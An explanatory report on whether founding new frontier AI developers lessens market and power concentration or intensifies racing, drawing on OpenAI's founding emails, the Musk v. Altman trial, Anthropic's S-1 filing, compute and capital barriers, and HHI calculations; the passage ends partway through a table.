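# Whether new frontier AI projects reduce or worsen concentration and racing

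## What the question asks and why founders have answered yes

A frontier AI project is an organisation, private or public, that tries to build artificial intelligence (AI) models as capable as the best in existence. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI research arm is DeepMind. xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, competes with them. Google was in the field first, and each of the other three grew out of a worry about, or a quarrel with, an existing company. OpenAI started in 2015 as an alternative to Google, a group of OpenAI's leaders left to form Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, launched xAI in 2023 to compete with it.

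People who share these worries disagree about whether founding another project helps. Some expect one more strong developer (any organisation that trains such models) to help stop a few companies from controlling advanced AI. Others expect it to make every developer hurry. Here, "entrant" means a frontier project that is new or newly serious. An entrant is a latecomer if others already lead, and the developers already at the frontier are the established leaders.

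### Market share, power and racing

Market concentration is the degree to which a few developers hold the field's sales, computing power or capability. A common measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among three developers scores about 3,333. If a fourth developer takes ten percent of the market, in equal parts from the other three, the score falls to 3 × 30² + 10² = 2,800. It falls regardless of what the newcomer's owners intend or how they treat safety.

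Power concentration is the degree to which a few people can direct events, including by political or military means. The index counts a company as one competitor however many people control it, so a market can become less concentrated while power does not. OpenAI's founders faced this problem themselves. By 2017 they had decided that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money, and Musk wanted control of it. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, testified in 2026 that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died, and that Musk had said it should perhaps pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, describes a structure that divides control. A company of the seven co-founders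 holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, while a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board.

What a founder means by spreading power also matters. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described one future in which a few companies control superintelligence and another in which people hold power in a decentralised way. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that he did not include a field of competing providers as an alternative. Altman proposes to spread access to the models, and on that reading OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still call the result decentralised.

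Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might arrive first. Anthropic's S-1 filing is a recent example. As the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do AI research.

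The fourth developer in the HHI example, which brought the index down by more than 500 points, may well add to this pressure. Suppose a developer is considering three more months of tests, and each rival has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a comparable model in that time. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent with two rivals and 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, with three. The 10 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that the older developers keep their pace when the newcomer arrives. It also leaves out how much a developer loses by coming second, a central concern of the formal race models. But it still shows how founding one new developer can worsen the race even as it lowers measured concentration.

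### The founders' reasons

OpenAI's founding is unusually well documented because Musk sued the company in 2024 and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles the released messages, including one from 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later, Altman proposed a mission of building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he considered the safest version of the future.

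Musk gave much the same reason. In April 2016 he wrote to an aide that AI's power should be widely distributed, with no one company or person in control, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." The public announcement (OpenAI, 2015) was milder and did not mention Google. In it, OpenAI introduced itself as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges and said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

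Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sketched how one more developer might make people safer in March 2016, for a magazine's fact checker. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check, though he did not claim to have all the answers. The argument requires several systems of comparable strength to exist at once, whereas the founders feared a single one. Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In an email that The Tech Emails Files list among the trial exhibits, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, later wrote to him and Altman of a shared fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

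At their trial in the spring of 2026, Musk and Altman both repeated this argument for starting OpenAI. Musk said that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015, and that "There was no counterbalance," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He traced the idea to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Altman testified that they started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. OpenAI's lawyer, however, told the jury that Musk mainly wanted to win the race with Google.

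The emails are better evidence than the testimony because they date from years before the lawsuit. They support the lofty reading and, in places, the lawyer's. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it got the best people in the world, and that he wanted it to have "a high sense of urgency". He could have wanted to beat DeepMind because he feared what it would do if it won.

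Musk sued Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's non-profit mission and enriching themselves. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). As two law professors, Murray and Andhov, stress in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), the jury ruled on timing and not on whether OpenAI had left its mission. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal.

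Anthropic's stated reason for starting is more about safety than about who controls the market. The company wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its founders thought AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps beginning within the decade, and were not confident that it would go well. In remarks quoted by Contrary Research, an investor's research site, chief executive Dario Amodei described a group inside OpenAI who believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, but that this was not enough because computing power does not teach a model its values. He said they trusted one another and left to build on both ideas. This case for a new company depends on its conduct, and would hold even in a crowded market if the company really was more careful than the others.

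xAI declared at its launch in 2023 that it wanted to understand the universe. Musk's defence of it in court sat awkwardly beside his case against OpenAI. Only developers who were not out for profit, he argued, could stop AI from "killing us all", and he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). When the lawyers asked why he had not set it up as a charity, he replied that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial, an exchange in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). In late 2022 he had called Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment in OpenAI a "bait and switch", and he launched xAI the following year. Distrust of OpenAI probably played some part. OpenAI's lawyers put it down to rivalry.

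### One more racer

The opposing argument is that each founder who distrusts the others adds another racer. In 2015 the people who feared Google had one company to worry about, and their remedy of founding a rival has since produced three more. The distrust continues. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Nobel and Turing prize winners were among those who signed a statement in November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Someone who accepts that judgement and reasons as Altman did in 2015 has grounds for founding a fifth company. The judge in the Musk case made a similar point when Musk's lawyers wanted to raise the risk of human extinction before the jury, saying she found it ironic that he was building a company in the same field.

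In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming a "competitive race without time for adequate ...". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conspicuous project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. These commitments are formally compatible, but staying at the cutting edge gives OpenAI a reason to race until the promise to assist applies, and OpenAI decides which rivals qualify. Altman's 2026 principles contain no such promise, but say there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before going further.

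Much of the disagreement depends on Altman's premise that AI was going to happen anyway. If he was right, a founder cannot prevent the technology, and it may be worth influencing who builds it instead. But the date may not be fixed. If an entrant brings powerful AI forward by two years, everyone, including the entrant, has two years less to learn how to control it. The founders' argument therefore holds only if the benefit of a better developer, or of several balanced ones, outweighs the harm from the lost time. The 2015 emails contain no attempt to compare the two.

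In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published version, warned Musk that OpenAI's approach might "increase the risk to the world". The correspondent was objecting to OpenAI giving its technology away, rather than to its founding. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and that sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime. His reply was sensible on safety, but it also shows how soon the founders allowed for a change in openness, one of the features that were supposed to set their project apart.

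### With the entrant and without it

Judging a new AI project requires comparing what happens with it to what would have happened without it. The difference is the project's counterfactual effect, which can be defined for any outcome, such as market concentration (measured by the HHI) or the number of months developers test a model before release. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. Comparing the number of companies before and after OpenAI's founding in 2015 is not enough to estimate this, because methods, chips and investors' willingness to fund AI changed over the same years, and because somebody else might have founded something like OpenAI if Altman and Musk had not.

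For a project that is still only a plan, the expected effect is an average:

p × (effect if it reaches the frontier) + (1 − p) × (effect if it falls short)

where p is the chance that it gets there. The second effect need not be zero. A project that never builds a leading model has still hired people, spent money and perhaps alarmed its rivals, and it may have done all this without ever becoming a counterweight to anyone.

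Rivals can react to a new project very early. On the day OpenAI announced itself, before it had a model, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team. This was hearsay, but OpenAI acted on it. According to Brockman's later account, the company raised the founding team's salaries the next day from $175,000 to $275,000. A bidding war for researchers is a milder reaction than a rushed release, but this one came before OpenAI was competing for the lead.

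The effect also depends on whose resources the entrant takes. A researcher who moves from the leader to the newcomer narrows the gap between them but adds little to the total effort, whereas money that would otherwise have gone into another industry increases the total. OpenAI hired Sutskever away from Google, whose founders tried to keep him. Anthropic drew Amodei and 14 other researchers from OpenAI, by Contrary Research's count. Altman complained in court that Musk had tried to poach OpenAI's staff for xAI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). If the people who left for Anthropic were OpenAI's more cautious ones, their departure may have made OpenAI less careful, which would count against founding Anthropic even if Anthropic itself behaved impeccably.

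Founders can also promise, but not guarantee, how the entrant itself will behave. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's mission statement included the word "safely" in every earlier tax filing but not in the one released in November 2025. The omission proves little about what the company does, but it is a reason to judge an entrant less by its founding documents than by how it is likely to act under commercial pressure some years later.

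Even people close to a new entrant find it hard to foresee whether it will reach the frontier. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and that December he put the probability of its being relevant at zero and wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Hassabis. By the time of the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. In 2016, Sutskever thought massive computer clusters were well worth having but mattered less than the ideas of top people. By 2019, training had become so expensive that OpenAI created a subsidiary to take investors' money, and Microsoft invested the first billion.

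## What a newcomer needs to reach the frontier

Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion up to 2045, mostly on computing power, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At that rate, the $1 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI in 2019 would last about five days. A newcomer does not have to match this spending, since much of Anthropic's computing power presumably serves customers whom a newcomer does not have. But it must train a model about as good as the leaders' best, which takes chips, money, data and skilled researchers. It also soon needs customers, or another source of money, to pay for the next model.

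In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) put much of the leaders' advantage down to economies of scale. Training a model is a large cost that a developer pays once. Adapting the model to a particular job costs far less, and answering one more question costs very little. If training costs F and serving one customer costs c, a developer with n customers spends

F/n + c

on each of them. Suppose F is $1 billion. With 100 million customers, training adds $10 to the cost of each, and with one million it adds $1,000. A newcomer with an equally good model and few customers must charge more, or lose money until it grows. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so an established leader spreads the cost over many lines of business as well.

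Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster.

### Computing power and capital

Developers spend so heavily on computing power because of scaling laws, which are measured patterns that let them predict how much a model will improve if they train it with more. Korinek and Vipra report that over 15 years, the computing power behind frontier models grew about fourfold a year and spending on it about threefold. They cite an estimate of $130 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Tripling that twice gives about $1.2 billion for 2025. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* gave a figure not far from that in November 2025, putting the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, soon to approach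 $1 billion. Extrapolating the trend one more year gives between $3.5 billion and $4 billion for 2026. Such estimates also tend to leave out the trial runs before the final one, and an inexperienced newcomer may need more of those.

Chips and cloud computing come from very few companies. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that Nvidia had 90 percent of the 2023 market for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, and that three companies have 74 percent of cloud computing. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on Nvidia by also running its models on chips from Amazon, Google and AMD. The software that divides the work among the different chips took "years of significant investment to build", according to the company's October 2026 filing, which Forlini (2026) reviewed for Fortune in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

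Established leaders also reserve capacity years ahead. Forlini found contracts worth $417 billion that start in 2026 or 2027 and run for up to 20 years, and another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. (The November total of $900.9 billion is so much larger that it probably includes other kinds of contract.) In September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the filing, described a plan that rests largely on agreements Anthropic cannot cancel. A data centre that has promised its chips to Anthropic cannot rent them to a newcomer. This is a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from arriving before rivals. It grows as a developer gains customers, because the developer can then safely reserve more capacity.

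Arranging computing power years in advance is a gamble. Some of Anthropic's agreements may require it to pay for capacity it does not use. Dario Amodei has said that the company must arrange its computing power years before it knows how much revenue that will bring, and that it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile. If demand fell below that, the leading companies would be in financial trouble, and a newcomer might find cheap chips to rent.

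As for capital, the OECD brief reports that the five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025 and forecasts $660 billion for 2026, a rise of 65 percent, though not all of it goes to AI. Google, Microsoft and Meta can fund much of their share from the profits of older businesses, which OpenAI and Anthropic cannot do. Axios noted that some analysts feared a cash squeeze at OpenAI. Anthropic has so far raised enough from investors to make up for this. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26 billion from a concurrent private sale. Together with a $65 billion round in May, that makes about $183 billion in six months.

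The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Nearly all of them make chips or rent out computing power, so they have a reason to invest in a company that will spend much of the money on those products. A newcomer could in principle attract similar investment, but it has no comparable orders to offer.

Entry is still possible for the very rich. xAI reached the top three on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this to show that anyone willing to spend enough could reach the frontier, but they were writing in November 2024, when the amounts needed were much smaller.

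### Data, researchers and customers

Established leaders have less of an advantage in data than in computing power. Google can train on YouTube, and Meta on Facebook and Instagram, while outsiders find it harder to collect this data. Other sites are also restricting access. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect pages. Developers that collected text before these restrictions still have it, but latecomers can spend money to replace some of what they missed. Developers now use computing power to produce synthetic data, which is training material written by other models. They can also buy ready-made environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on.

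User feedback is the input that grows most directly with use. A developer can see from customers' conversations where its model fails, train on them, and attract more customers with the better model. Korinek and Vipra doubt that this loop matters much, because such data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the lagging firm if each extra batch is worth sufficiently less than the one before. For example, a newcomer may learn much more from its first million conversations than a leader does from another hundred million.

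Researchers who can build frontier models want to work where the computing power is, and with one another, so a newcomer usually has to hire them from the leading labs and pay extra. Training new researchers takes years, so in the short run higher pay mostly moves the same people around, as it did when OpenAI and DeepMind bid against each other for OpenAI's first team.

The leaders can also hire a newcomer's staff all at once. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI, a young developer, and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon struck a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models contributed heavily to all three deals.

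Even so, researchers may be the easiest input for a well-known founder to obtain. Jeff Dean left Google, where he was chief scientist, and started Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that thousands of people applied within a day, and that the company had a team of 43 after more than 400 in-person interviews.

Revenue from customers funds the next model, but customers tend to stay with the provider they already use. Late in 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, yet OpenAI still had far more users than any of the others. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to its early start. By June 2026, however, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, largely because it had focused early on selling to businesses. Anthropic was founded six years after OpenAI, and it seems to have pursued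 different customers instead of having to persuade OpenAI's users to switch.

The next newcomer may find this harder. The OECD expects switching to become more expensive as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) become more integrated into companies' computer systems. The largest technology companies can also bundle AI with software that customers already use. An established leader also has income to reinvest. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion, a little over twice the $5.6 billion it spent on computing power.

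A latecomer that matches last year's best model can also sell it for only about half of what the leader charged at the time. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving every year.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The barrier that could eventually matter most is the leader's use of its own models to speed up research, which OpenAI did not face in 2015. If a developer has better models for its own use than its competitors do, its researchers write code and run experiments faster. They finish the next model sooner, and that model speeds up their work again. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. They argue that the leader can keep increasing its lead as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help,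 and the first developer to have such a model ends up with a monopoly.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

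Both accounts could be true, because if each advance is harder than the last, help from AI may be what keeps progress steady. But unlike the November remark, the October report rests on measurements, and these give no sign that help from AI was letting DeepMind pull away from anyone.

Using AI to develop better AI sets a newcomer back only if the leaders gain more from it than the newcomer does. Anyone can rent the models that the leaders sell, so the gap widens only to the extent that the leaders keep better models to themselves. This is why Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' most capable tools.

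### What latecomers can borrow

Latecomers can learn a lot from whoever went first. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google's competitors built their companies on it. Most developers shared such findings quite freely until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have become more secretive since, so a company that starts now gets less of this help than Anthropic did in 2021. But from the scaling laws and the leaders' success, it still knows roughly what its money should buy.

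Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and run or modify them. A newcomer can take such a model and pay only for improving it. Meta was itself a latecomer when it released its first Llama model in February 2023. The model was clearly below the frontier, and Korinek and Vipra think that releasing it openly was Meta's only way to be relevant. The OECD credits open models with lowering the cost of entry and putting pressure on the leaders' prices. But open models have usually been some months behind the best, so a newcomer that builds on one usually starts behind the frontier.

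A latecomer can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The latecomer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, may discard those that fail some check, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheap because the model learns from finished solutions instead of having to find them by trial and error. But a developer can distil only what somebody else's model can already do, and only while it has access to that model, so distillation works well for following the leaders but is unlikely to be enough to overtake them.

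How much Chinese developers owe to it is disputed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a LessWrong post, divides their capability into two parts. One comes from domestic chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and returning employees, purchased training environments, the use of American models in research, and distillation. The post singles out distillation because it plausibly has a large influence and would be comparatively easy to stop.

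AI developers can rent computing power, even from competitors. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it, and the filing warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about Anthropic's business from its orders. Anthropic has therefore begun to lease its own data centres, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A newcomer that rents computing power would face the same risks and have less money to lease data centres of its own.

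This help has let some newcomers enter the market. The OECD tracks which developers offer the best performance available at a given price, and over three years their number rose from two to eight, including specialised newcomers from the United States and China. Few models held such a position for more than a few months. Because a cheap and fairly modest model can qualify, the count is better evidence that newcomers can compete on value than that they can build the most capable model.

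### The gap in months

For the most capable models, a useful measure is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that pace, a developer that is 14 points behind is a year behind. If it wants to catch up in two years, it has to gain those 14 points and also the 28 that the leader will add in the meantime. That makes 42 points, or 21 a year. More generally, if the frontier rises by g points a year, a developer that is G points behind and wants to catch up in T years must gain

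g + G/T

points a year. To catch up in one year it would need 28, and in three years about 19. Reaching the leader's present score is much easier. At 21 points a year the latecomer gets there in eight months, but by then the leader is still more than nine points ahead.

How long a latecomer needs to catch up depends heavily on the leader's speed. Suppose AI-assisted research made the leader 30 percent faster, an invented figure, and did nothing for the latecomer. The frontier would then rise by 18.2 points a year, and a latecomer gaining 21 points a year would need five years to catch up instead of two.

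The gaps among the leaders are short. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is a little over four months of progress at the usual pace. Eight days after Fable's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly matched its score.

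The best open-weight models are only slightly further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days these models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. On a scale where scores rise 14 points a year, 93 days is less than four points, though Raschka's comparison may not match Epoch's.

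DeepSeek, whose open-weight models made it the best-known Chinese developer, is no longer an exception. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that a wider group of Chinese companies was increasingly matching its advances, and that the best Chinese models were within about 3 percent of the best American ones, the smallest gap yet. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, and a small gap in scores can understate the leader's advantage. A model that scores 94 percent on a test makes twice as many mistakes as one that scores 97 percent.

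Ahmed (2026) was more pessimistic in November, writing in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, which limit the chips China can buy, and a crackdown on distillation. Ahmed was forecasting, whereas Raschka measured one strong model as it stood, so they can both be right. Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier but have not passed it.

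Schaeffer and tilmanr want to know how large the gap would be if the American developers slowed down, which counting months does not settle. On their account, a country whose progress was mostly homegrown would keep catching up, while one that depended on American models would also slow down because it would have fewer new abilities to copy. The same goes for any newcomer, so one that relies on distillation may look close to the leaders in every comparison and still be unable to lead.

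Meta is a different case, because it never lacked money, chips or data. On the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used in November 2024, where people judge pairs of answers, its best model stood 73 points below OpenAI's. The leaderboard's formula gives the stronger model a chance of

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

of winning a comparison, where Δ is the difference in points. For 73 points that is about 60 percent, a fairly narrow defeat. Meta rebuilt its AI organisation in 2025, and in October 2026 it introduced Muse Wonder, for which it claimed the best results yet on tasks for agents.

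Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, was less impressed, giving a score of 44 to Muse Wonder (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026) and 65 to Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026) on its Intelligence Index. It did not rate the fuller version of Muse Wonder. Meta's cheaper model, Muse Ember, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. The 21-point gap is wide for a company with Meta's resources, though it cannot be converted into months because Epoch's rate of 14 points a year does not apply to this index. Rebuilding had made Meta a strong competitor on price but had not brought it back to the frontier.

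These comparisons cover only public models, so they probably understate the leaders' advantage. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If a leader uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, a latecomer that releases its models immediately and appears three months behind is actually seven months behind. If safety concerns make the leaders hold models back for longer, the public gap will shrink even as the real one grows. Latecomers would also have less to distil, because they cannot query unreleased models.

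### The newest companies

Investors have nevertheless kept funding newcomers. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, founded Safe Superintelligence the next month, and had raised more than $1 billion by November 2025, according to Axios. Mira Murati, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, announced Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Discovery Loop closed a first round of $1.2 billion in December 2026, as BNN Bloomberg's *AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026) reported. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was one of its investors, so an established leader now owns part of a company that its former chief scientist started.

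These sums are enormous for young companies but small for a frontier project. Discovery Loop's funding would have paid for about one frontier training run at the 2025 trend cost, with nothing left for salaries, trial runs or a second attempt. Anthropic raised about 150 times as much in six months. To train at the frontier, a company with a budget like this has to find a much cheaper method or use its early results to raise far more money.

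Dean is betting on a cheaper method. Discovery Loop has already run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure, and he says its staff are at least ten times as productive per person as the team has seen elsewhere. He does not specify how he measured this, and the company is three months old. If he is right, its 43 people can do the work of at least 430, which would help with the shortage of researchers but not the shortage of chips. The company says it aims to build AI that solves important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. This is a narrower goal than building the best general model, although a system that was very good at machine-learning research could lead to one indirectly.

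Safe Superintelligence aims at the frontier or beyond it, as its name indicates, but many of the other new AI companies do not. According to Axios' survey of new companies, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, planned to work on models that reason about the real world, Jeff Bezos was backing Project Prometheus to improve the manufacture of cars and spacecraft, and Periodic Labs, led by a former OpenAI researcher, was applying AI to science. *Chesky plans AI lab, entering competition with Altman's OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, plans to back a company focused on user interaction and design.

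Companies like these may make useful products and good profits without ever offsetting the power of Google or OpenAI. They can still draw researchers and money away from the leaders, but perhaps only for a while. Axios expected that the giants could absorb promising start-ups that lacked resources, bringing former employees and their ideas back in-house.

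## Whether new developers make the market less concentrated

By the OECD's count, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few sellers dominate it. The HHI would be about 213 (10,000/47) if all 47 companies had equal shares, but their shares are far from equal.

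Web traffic gives an idea of how unequal developers' market shares are. In May 2026, ChatGPT had 65 percent of visits to chatbots, Google's Gemini 22 percent and xAI's Grok 3 percent, according to the Similarweb figures in Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026). These three contribute 65² + 22² + 3² = 4,718 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The remaining 10 percent adds at most 100 more, if it all belongs to one company. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

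Shares of visits, however, don't reliably indicate shares of revenue. Anthropic had at most 10 percent of visits, yet it was ahead of OpenAI as a business by June, because companies mostly connect their own software to its models instead of using the chatbot. Shares of revenue are harder to work out. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the second. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* repeats an estimate by The Information that OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter. Sales are growing too fast to calculate a market share from figures two quarters apart, and Google's income from its models is mixed in with its income from search and cloud computing.

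The quick turnover among the eight developers that offer the best quality for a price is better evidence of competition. The OECD draws here on a working paper by Demirer and colleagues, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), and notes that newer models displace those of both the technology giants and specialised developers. The paper uses data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever of many models they choose. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably switch more often than a company that has built one developer's agents into its computer systems.

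The fall of nearly 80 percent in quality-adjusted prices over the same 27 months may also reflect competition, but lower costs could have contributed. Chips and training methods were improving throughout, and even a monopolist normally lowers its prices when its costs fall. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. A lower price per token does not always make AI cheaper to use, because, as the OECD points out, agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price falls by 80 percent and the agent uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 times as much as before.

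### The chips and clouds underneath

The markets for chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the number of model developers would suggest. Nvidia had 90 percent of the graphics-processor market in 2023, which alone puts that market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 8,100 or more. The three largest cloud companies had 74 percent of their market. If their shares were equal, they would add 3 × (74/3)², or about 1,825, to that market's index, and unequal shares would add more.

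The market for AI models can be crowded even when the markets for chips and cloud computing are concentrated, because it is easier to enter. A new model developer can start from published research or someone else's open-weight model, and it can rent its computers. A new chip designer needs years of development, access to a handful of specialised factories, and software good enough that customers will abandon the programs they wrote for Nvidia's chips. A new cloud company has to pay for buildings and power before it has any customers.

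This difference also affects who profits from entry. New developers compete for users, which pushes down the price of models, but they all need chips, which pushes up the price of chips as long as supply grows slowly. Anthropic spent about 48 cents of every dollar it received in the second quarter of 2026 on computing power. If a new developer takes a dollar of sales from an old one and likewise spends half of it on the same few suppliers, model sales are spread across more developers, but the suppliers lose nothing.

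Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power and also sell their own models. The OECD warns that such companies can favour their own products and deny rivals the inputs they need. It has a similar worry about developers that let only selected partners use their best models, as Anthropic did when it limited its Mythos models to a small group of companies for security reasons. The OECD thinks this could give those partners an undue advantage, which means that a developer that began as a competitor to the established companies can also restrict competition by choosing who gets access to its models.

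A large new customer can also weaken the suppliers' control of the market. Anthropic's orders have given Amazon and Google a reason to make chips that compete with Nvidia's. But in May the market research firm IDC (2026) noted that Anthropic's largest new agreement at the time was for Nvidia chips, and concluded that the alternatives were not close to displacing Nvidia in the biggest data centres.

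### When the leader buys the newcomer

An entrant's effect on concentration depends on whose customers it wins and on whether it stays independent. Suppose four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A newcomer then wins 10 percent by taking five points from each of the two smallest, and the index falls to 2,850. If the leader buys the newcomer and keeps its customers, the index rises to 3,650, well above where it began. In general, when companies with shares a and b merge, the index goes up by

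(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

which in this case is 2 × 40 × 10 = 800.

| Situation | Shares (percent) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Before entry | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| Newcomer takes 5 points from each of the two smallest | 40, 30, 15, 5, 10 | 2,850 |
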